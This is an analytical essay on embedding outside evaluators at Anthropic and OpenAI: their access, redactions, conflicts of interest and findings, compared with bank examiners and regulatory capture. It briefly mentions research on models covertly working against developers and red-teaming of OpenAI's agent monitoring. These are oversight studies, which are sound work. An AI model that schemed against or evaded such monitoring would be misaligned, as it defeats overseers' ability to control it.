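Ethics and safety staff depend on the company they examine for their salaries. Outside evaluators avoid that problem because they work for other organisations, but until 2026 they usually saw little of a company beyond the models it was about to release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some of them desks, equipment and access to internal systems. Neither company can fire an evaluator, but each can limit what evaluators see and remove material from their reports.

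### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, is an example of the older arrangement. According to METR's summary (2026), published on 1 September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model. METR worked unpaid and drafted the summary, but Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the text.

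Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, thought this kind of testing came too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An evaluator can't learn about these procedures by testing the finished product. Apollo said that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It concluded that evaluators needed the same access as employees.

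On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators, in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trained them. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Both companies have also cited a looser commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

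### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic says they can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can. METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report.

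Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power it uses. Evaluators would therefore see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. This partly substitutes for public disclosure, but it depends on readers trusting the evaluators' judgement, and they need to trust it more when the company removes more of the evidence.

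Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators needed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI set out its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator has a defined task, and OpenAI provides the models, records and conversations that it thinks the task requires. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

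| Evaluator and host | Task | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from the company's models and safety practices | Internal tools and systems, much as the company's own risk team does | Its own reports, with narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed only in outline | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records, all from that one run | Its own findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
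| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some researchers | Two reports, subject to redactions and a rule on employee conversations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Assess how well the company's own tests detect problems such as deception (six weeks) | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Its own report, subject to redactions, with nothing on models used only internally |
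| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Model internals | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning here is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run, but it has no agreement with OpenAI to look at any other run in this first phase.

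OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. In Apollo's case, the redacted information can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to describe its working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

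A less familiar restriction is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the restriction, because one engineer's remark may be mistaken or out of date. But evaluators talk to employees partly to learn what is missing from the records, which is the hardest information to establish independently.

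Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published a detailed list of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends, after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

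The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, since risks from internal use were one of Apollo's main reasons for wanting evaluators inside. Transluce will still have access to at least one such model, and the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. That committee can delay a release, so the private version could have more effect on OpenAI than the public one. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, whereas Viseu had no similar way around an unhelpful manager at Cornell.

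### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has a list of approved contacts. If an employee not on the list approaches Apollo's evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

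Von Arx also complained that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system where employees discuss their work. An evaluator who reads only formal records will miss many of the doubts that staff raise with each other. Interviews can make up for some of this, and Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". The contact list makes this help less likely, because an employee with a concern about a manager may not want the company to know about the conversation. OpenAI's recent dismissal of METR's technical contact may also have made employees more careful.

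OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the list, and could use the confirmation process for things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". That seems true of some of the access, since outsiders rarely get to examine unfinished versions of a model or its raw reasoning.

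But the lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI offered less access than its chief executive had promised two months earlier. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose four credible organisations when nobody was forcing it to, and he accepts that it may have met its commitment under the White House accord. But he notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and he suspects the company is retreating from that pledge. It is too soon to know whether he is right, because Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

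The dispute continued into December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI took the job to be only "one part of one model's training". He may have been referring to the first of its two stages, but this is still much less than the announced task, which also covered safety tests and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

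Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and it accepted them seven weeks after arguing that meaningful testing required the same access as an employee. It may have thought that some access was better than none, or that a pilot would lead to more. Either way, OpenAI learned that a respected evaluator would accept weaker terms than it had publicly demanded. The right to describe those terms did at least let Apollo criticise OpenAI while the pilot was still going on, whereas Viseu published her criticisms of Cornell eight years after she left.

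### Payment and conflicts of interest

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations but accepts access and free tokens (units of model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Taking no payment makes it easier for evaluators to publish unwelcome findings, but they can do little evaluation if the companies withdraw access.

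Anthropic pays Accenture, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. One contract is unlikely to make a firm of Accenture's size dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture still has an incentive to keep its client happy.

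Goodfire's position is the hardest to classify. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's analysis is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve the company's models, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The analysis could still make models safer, but the public learns less from it about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

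Evaluators and companies also recruit from the same small group of people. During METR's study at Anthropic, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually restrict how soon someone can move between an evaluator and the company.

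Gyges thinks the problem goes well beyond individual job offers. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's power to revoke that authority is the strongest of these points, because it would matter even if METR's staff had never met anyone from Anthropic. The social ties are a reason for caution, but they do not show that METR softened a finding.

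### What METR examined at Anthropic

METR's first major report from this period, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, appeared on 5 November 2026. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build better ones might improve them faster than anyone can check their safety.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, about as long as a STIR visit, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. It began two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access in October, so it is only a partial test of those terms. METR reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, and held about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline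 individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which people or software can grade clearly. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

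Part of the evidence was a score that combines many benchmark results. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

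METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of improvement had exactly doubled and the effects of the causes add up, Anthropic would still have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

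The interviews and informal evidence helped METR judge how seriously to take some of the larger claims. In Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. If OpenAI's rule on conversations had applied, METR might have needed company confirmation before publishing some of what Anthropic's staff told it.

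### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but reported that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. A table in the report describes what METR saw but could not publish, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

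The missing evidence matters because a reader who has only the benchmark results could reasonably believe that progress had barely accelerated or that it had nearly tripled. METR settled on a factor of about two partly because of material that Anthropic removed, and METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason and partly a safety one, since detailed instructions for faster research could also speed up competitors. It is also commercially convenient, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish more or less acknowledged. According to Brinsa, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that the redactions made the work harder to check, and that the details were commercially sensitive.

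In October, Anthropic described its redaction right as narrow. A company that can redact only a few kinds of information can still remove most of a report's evidence if the report is about those kinds. A study of how fast a company improves its models, for example, will rely on the information its competitors would most like to have. The same right might do much less damage to a report on whether staff follow a safety procedure.

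Before the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which gives her personal views, that outsiders should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can copy methods that work, scientists without a financial interest in AI can join the debate, and readers can tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra thought that METR's earlier report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, and that a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The November assessment fell well short of that standard.

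METR's right to disclose the redactions limited the harm. Without it, readers might have assumed that METR's conclusion rested only on the published benchmarks, and judged it either careless or better supported than it was. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that uses this right firmly may therefore lose access later, and outsiders would not necessarily know why a company had chosen a different evaluator.

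Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusion a week after the work ended, in the month the company planned to go public. The conclusion was awkward for Amodei, who had just called on the industry to slow down. Investors may have minded less, because faster progress can make a company look more valuable.

### The August risk report

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines what Anthropic had told the public in August about its models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

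METR could compare the public report with a private version, and Brinsa quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

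The public statement may have been literally true, but it would have left a reader more confident than Anthropic was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is the best example so far of what inside access can add, because testing a released model would not have revealed that the company's private estimate was less certain than its public one. At Cornell, Viseu could not get the document she needed for a similar check.

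### Decisions that changed

The clearest example of a company responding to METR's criticism came before any of these agreements. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It published its original review and an updated one, in which it anticipated changes to the public report. On the scale of change, revising a risk report is at most a change in procedure, but it matters more than most paperwork because Anthropic uses these reports to explain why its models are safe enough.

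OpenAI made a more practical change after METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the way it monitors its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. If OpenAI is right, the fixes are also a change in procedure, and probably a more useful one than many that STIR visitors recorded.

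METR's work may have had a larger effect at Anthropic, though the evidence is weak. On 4 December EconoTimes reported that the company would delay its next major pretraining run, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, until at least January 2027. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use newly trained frontier models in their work. Both decisions address the kind of acceleration that METR had described a month earlier. But EconoTimes does not attribute either decision to METR, and Amodei had named this danger and called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still collecting data. Anthropic may well have made the same decisions without an evaluator working inside the company.

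The original plan for the assessment also included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result would have helped anyone judge whether the company's spending matched its public concern about safety. METR could report that Anthropic had dropped the check, but it could not insist on carrying it out.

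The OpenAI pilots have had little time to influence anything. Transluce's staff were due to start their six weeks in early December, and Apollo's four months run into 2027. If OpenAI changes a training method or delays a model after one of these assessments, the public reports may not show why, particularly if the evidence concerns a model that OpenAI has not released.

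## Resident bank examiners and the evidence on capture

Anthropic has likened its METR team to resident bank examiners, the public officials who work inside large banks to check that the banks are sound. Dario Amodei had written in his September essay that embedding evaluators "has precedent in the banking industry". The comparison is useful because economists have far more data on bank examiners than anyone has on embedded social scientists. But examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and some of them still seem to have deferred to the banks.

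### What resident examiners do

US bank examiners work for public bodies: the regional banks of the Federal Reserve (the central bank), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and state banking departments. The largest banks have teams of examiners assigned to them all year. Hirtle and Kovner (2020) explain in *Bank Supervision* that examiners read internal reports, question auditors, risk managers and directors, and check whether transactions followed the bank's own policies.

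Until the early 1990s, bank examiners mostly assessed a bank once a year by the quality of its loans. They now spend much of their time on how it manages risk. This requires "soft" information, such as whether traders take the risk managers seriously. Such information takes effort to collect and judgement to interpret. METR needs the same kind of information about Anthropic's safety practices.

According to Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, examiners who find a problem usually start with a confidential notice that tells the bank what to fix. The bank writes a plan, and the supervisors approve it and track its progress. If the bank is too slow, the supervisors can issue a public order, impose a fine, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers.

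METR has none of these powers. It can criticise a safety practice, but it cannot set Anthropic a deadline for changing it. A bank examiner could have insisted on the check of computing power that Anthropic dropped. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, while a bank has to admit its examiners, and obstructing them is a federal crime. Gyges is right that a bank cannot opt out, but he exaggerates when he writes that bank regulators "will send bank employees to prison", because that takes prosecutors and a court.

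METR has a right to publish that examiners mostly lack, since bank ratings and most demands that banks fix problems are confidential. Publicity can be effective. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began publishing the results of stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Hirtle and Kovner report that Kohn and Liang interviewed bankers and supervisors about the tests and concluded that banks had improved their risk management, largely because the Federal Reserve disclosed its review of their internal processes. But banks faced more than bad publicity, because the Federal Reserve could also restrict their dividends.

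### How an examiner comes to agree with the host

Capture happens when examiners come to serve their host organization's interests or see things its way. It is hard to identify because examiners may agree with the host because it is right. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, but that agreement alone is not evidence of capture. Capture can happen in different ways, and each needs a separate test.

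| Route to capture | How it works | What would distinguish it from honest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the host for money or access | The examiner avoids findings that could cost the next contract or visit | The same examiner is harsher on hosts that cannot end the relationship |
| Selection of agreeable people | The host or the examiner's employer chooses, or keeps, people who already think as the host does | Qualified people who were passed over reach harsher conclusions from the same evidence |
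| Control of information | The examiner judges honestly, but only from what the host provides | The conclusion changes when someone sees the full records or arrives unannounced |
| Shared outlook from long contact | The examiner gradually adopts the host's assumptions | Newcomers judge the same evidence more harshly, and later events prove them right |
| Hope of later employment | The examiner avoids offending a possible employer | People who later join the host were milder than their colleagues, especially just before they left |

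A test of whether long-serving examiners share a bank's outlook has to include later events, because these examiners also know more. A newcomer may be alarmed by a practice that an experienced colleague correctly considers harmless.

Selection and information control can both lead to capture without anyone being dishonest or changing their mind. Asking evaluators whether they feel under pressure would not reveal either one.

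### David Beim's review of the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Dudley gave Beim unlimited access on the understanding that the results would stay private, according to ProPublica (republished in PropertyCasualty360, 2014, and Common Dreams, 2014).

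Beim's report described a culture of groupthink, in which managers decided by consensus and layers of review weakened findings. Examiners were afraid to make mistakes or contradict their superiors. Gatekeepers controlled information and used their position to protect the banks. Some staff thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had therefore been slow to follow up on problems. One supervisor said he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

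These employees are more believable because they were criticising their own institution in a report they had no reason to expect the public to read. But Beim collected their opinions after the financial crisis, when everyone was looking for an explanation, and he had no comparison group of examiners whose banks had stayed healthy. Many economists with no ties to the banks also failed to foresee the crisis, so some of what looked like deference may have been an honest mistake.

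Much of the softening that Beim described happened inside the New York Fed, after examiners had reported a problem. A bank does not need to influence its resident examiners if their managers will tone down the findings. An investigator would have to compare the examiners' drafts with the final versions to detect this.

### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Carmen Segarra was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired after the crisis. She joined in late 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in September 2014.

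In one recording, Segarra's manager, Michael Silva, called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The examiners questioned Goldman about the deal but did not stop it. Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Silva pressed her to soften this conclusion because Goldman had some kind of policy. She refused and soon lost her job.

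The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had fired Segarra solely for her performance. She sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. That November a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the subject. Hockett (2014), a legal scholar who had recently worked with the New York Fed's legal department, referred in his testimony to "possible shortcomings" in carrying out the recommendations that followed the crisis.

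Segarra's recordings are better evidence than conversations reconstructed from memory, such as Viseu's at Cornell, and they leave little doubt that Silva argued for a milder finding. But Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose what to broadcast, so the recordings can't show how often this happened. Silva's argument may also have had some merit, since having a poor policy is different from having none.

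If the New York Fed did dismiss her for being too firm, it was selecting for agreeable examiners, and dismissals can do this as effectively as hiring. One dismissal cannot establish a pattern. The evidence would be stronger if examiners who resisted changes to their findings left more often than equally competent colleagues who accepted them.

The FDIC recently set up procedures to ensure that managers consult the examination team before substantially changing its findings, according to *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The procedures are a safeguard against managers softening findings without explanation, though managers can still overrule the team after consulting it.

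### Do examiners go easy on future employers?

Bank examiners often move to better-paid jobs in the industry, which gives them a motive for leniency. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested this with career histories from a professional networking website. They collected 35,604 profiles of current and former employees of banking regulators, removed duplicates, and followed the careers of the remaining people, about 34,000, over 25 years.

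If examiners earned jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave for the private sector when and where regulators are strict. Researchers tested this prediction, measuring strictness by the most severe formal actions in each state and year, such as cease-and-desist orders. They found instead that more regulators left for private jobs around periods of strict enforcement, and even more people joined the regulatory agencies.

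Lucca and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable, so banks pay more for people who have it. This gives regulators a different temptation, to favour complicated rules that only former regulators understand.

They describe their evidence as "admittedly naïve to some extent". The data show how many people moved, but not whether a particular examiner softened a report while waiting for an offer. A few examiners could have done so without changing the totals. People who post their careers online may also differ from those who don't.

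Studies that link individual regulators' behaviour to their later jobs have conflicting results. Lucca and colleagues cite Agarwal and others, who found that more state regulators moved to the private sector when they had given banks harsher ratings. They also cite a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone companies. It found that commissioners who later worked in the industry had voted more often in its favour during their last year in office. This resembles the pattern the table describes for hope of later employment, though commissioners are political appointees and much more visible than bank examiners.

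There is no comparable data for AI evaluators, and their disclosure rules are still basic. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. Its checklist covers whether evaluators also work for the company they are evaluating or its direct competitors, but not recent jobs or pending offers. The METR team could therefore correctly answer "No" about simultaneous employment despite one member's job talks with Anthropic, which METR disclosed separately. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

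Bak-Coleman also points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. A reader should know this, but any bias might well be against OpenAI rather than in its favor, given his complaint about the company's economic research.

### Money, access and the choice of examiner

An examiner's independence depends more on whether the host can withhold funding than on who provides it. The OCC gets most of its income from mandatory fees on the banks it supervises. The scholars embedded at Cornell and SynBERC, by contrast, depended on centres that could end their jobs or replace their leader.

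Banks can change supervisors by switching between a national and a state charter. Hirtle and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Rezende, who found that banks typically received a better rating from the new supervisor. This could mean that banks shop around for leniency or that supervisors compete for them, but it could also mean that banks tend to switch when their condition is improving.

METR has been unusually open about its dependence on companies. It writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong working relationships with them, and that this affected the project's design and some of its judgements. It gave companies a "silent exit option" and set itself a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims.

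This is direct evidence, from METR itself, that dependence on access influenced what it published. It does not show that METR changed a main conclusion, and evaluators also leave out weak claims for good reasons. Comparing the omitted claims with equally well-supported favourable ones that METR kept would show whether METR left them out because they were weak.

Gyges also describes an indirect financial connection between METR and Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood the money would go to METR, but says he can't prove it. Even if he is right, an indirect donor has much less control over METR's findings than Anthropic has over METR's access.

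Dependence can also make an evaluator harsher. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, one of Goodfire's shareholders would benefit from bad news about OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard requires disclosure of such a stake but does not prohibit it. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets the stricter condition that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations they embed, or have other significant commercial business with them.

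### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Beim and Segarra described failures, but neither could show how banks would have behaved with less supervision. Economists have a better way to study this, but they have to account for how supervisors choose where to focus. Because supervisors pay more attention to risky banks, a simple comparison of banks with more and less supervision would make supervision look harmful.

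Hirtle and colleagues got around this by comparing banks across Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, and examiners give extra attention to the largest banks in each. A bank that ranks near the top in one district might rank only in the middle in another. The researchers used records of examiners' hours to confirm that the top-ranked banks received more attention, even after accounting for size and complexity. They then matched those banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

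The more closely supervised banks had roughly 15 to 25 percent lower rates of non-performing loans (loans that borrowers had stopped repaying properly) and less volatile earnings. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20 percent more supervisory hours is associated with a 9 to 10 percent reduction in volatility, which they equate to an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The reduction in risk was greater during downturns, when a bank failure does the most harm. Profits were no lower, and growth was not significantly slower.

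This design is much stronger than those of the nanotechnology studies because it includes a credible comparison group. But being the biggest bank in a district may bring other advantages, such as less competition, and Hirtle and colleagues can't fully rule this out. All three also worked for the New York Fed, which had an interest in the answer.

Other researchers have found similar effects by different methods. In several studies reviewed by Hirtle and Kovner, banks generally became riskier and less profitable after agencies closed local offices and gave the work to staff farther away. Rezende and Wu found that banks just above a size threshold, which were examined more often, had lower loan losses and higher profits than banks just below it.

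The office closures are evidence against the idea that proximity mainly produces capture. If nearby examiners had been too friendly to be useful, moving them away should have done little harm. Proximity seems to have helped on average, although some examiners may still have been captured.

Supervision may also harm borrowers. Several studies found that stricter supervision reduced lending, particularly after the European Union moved its largest banks to a common supervisor in 2014. Hirtle and Kovner conclude that supervision reduces risk with little loss of profit and that the evidence on lending is mixed. They also conclude that recent work suggests capture "might not play a large role" in the United States and Europe.

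None of these studies separates the effect of an examiner's presence from that of the examiner's powers. Even when a bank fixes a problem after only a conversation, it knows that supervisors could order it to. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision might work partly by giving a bank's own risk managers more influence, but they did not test this. If they are right, an outsider with no power to issue orders might still give more influence to staff who share the outsider's concerns, though probably less than an examiner would.

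### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation moves examiners to another bank before they become too attached to the one they supervise. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve require rotation every five years, but the FDIC does not. The GAO raised this in 2024, after reviewing the 2023 bank failures, and again in its letter of 8 June 2026. It warned that leaving certain case managers in place could compromise their independence, and said that rotation would help ensure that decisions to escalate a problem are "independent and evidence-based".

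The letter gives a reason for rotation but no evidence that it works. The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, so a rotation rule was not enough to prevent a failure. If the supervisor who spoke to Beim was right that capture can begin within three weeks, rotating examiners every five years would do little to prevent it.

Rotation also loses expertise, although nobody seems to have measured the loss directly. Soft information is less valuable out of context, and a new examiner has to learn which internal reports matter and whom to ask. The office closures suggest that losing this familiarity can be harmful, but they also made examiners travel farther, which ordinary rotation need not do. Having the old and new examiners overlap would preserve some of the knowledge, but it might also pass on the old examiner's assumptions.

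Bringing in a second examiner avoids some of this loss. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, and Agarwal and colleagues found persistent differences between the two supervisors' ratings. At least one supervisor's judgement must therefore depend on more than the bank's condition, though the differences don't show which one is right. Hirtle and Kovner also cite Fraccaroli, who found fewer bad loans in countries where a central bank shares supervision with another agency, and attributes this to two agencies being harder to capture than one. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum similarly asks companies to embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree.

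Cooling-off periods address examiners' hopes of later jobs at the banks they oversee. US law bars senior examiners, for one year after they leave government, from working for a bank they recently oversaw. PBS quotes Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, calling for "a lifetime ban" on regulators joining institutions they had regulated.

Such a ban would make the job less attractive to people with other options. Lucca and colleagues found that about 88 percent of people who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later, and that the most educated left soonest. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports their warning that limits on job moves could make it harder to recruit and keep talented people. This is a reason to prefer a short ban on joining the same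 bank to a permanent one, especially since their data give little support to the idea that examiners generally trade leniency for jobs.

Both safeguards also need enough qualified people. The Federal Reserve has about 3,700 professional supervisory staff. METR has about 35 employees in total, by Gyges's account, and six of them are already assigned to Anthropic.

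## What the cases predict for AI labs

The table below compares the main cases, including two that closely resemble the present situation of AI companies. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) describes how ethicists, lawyers and social scientists spent more than four years with a group building a care robot in Munich. In March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems.

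| Case | Who pays | People | Decision point | Power to decide | Freedom to publish | Highest level of change documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial | Doctoral research at the same university | One | Students' choices at the bench | None | Academic, but the adviser ran the host | Procedure |
| STIR | A public grant | Usually one per laboratory | Experiments under way | None | Academic, with confidentiality at a company | Research direction, inside a project |
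| Arizona State centre | Its own public grant | A whole centre | Workshops and forums, mostly away from particular decisions | None, apart from part-funding some students | Free | Research direction of individual students, on thin evidence |
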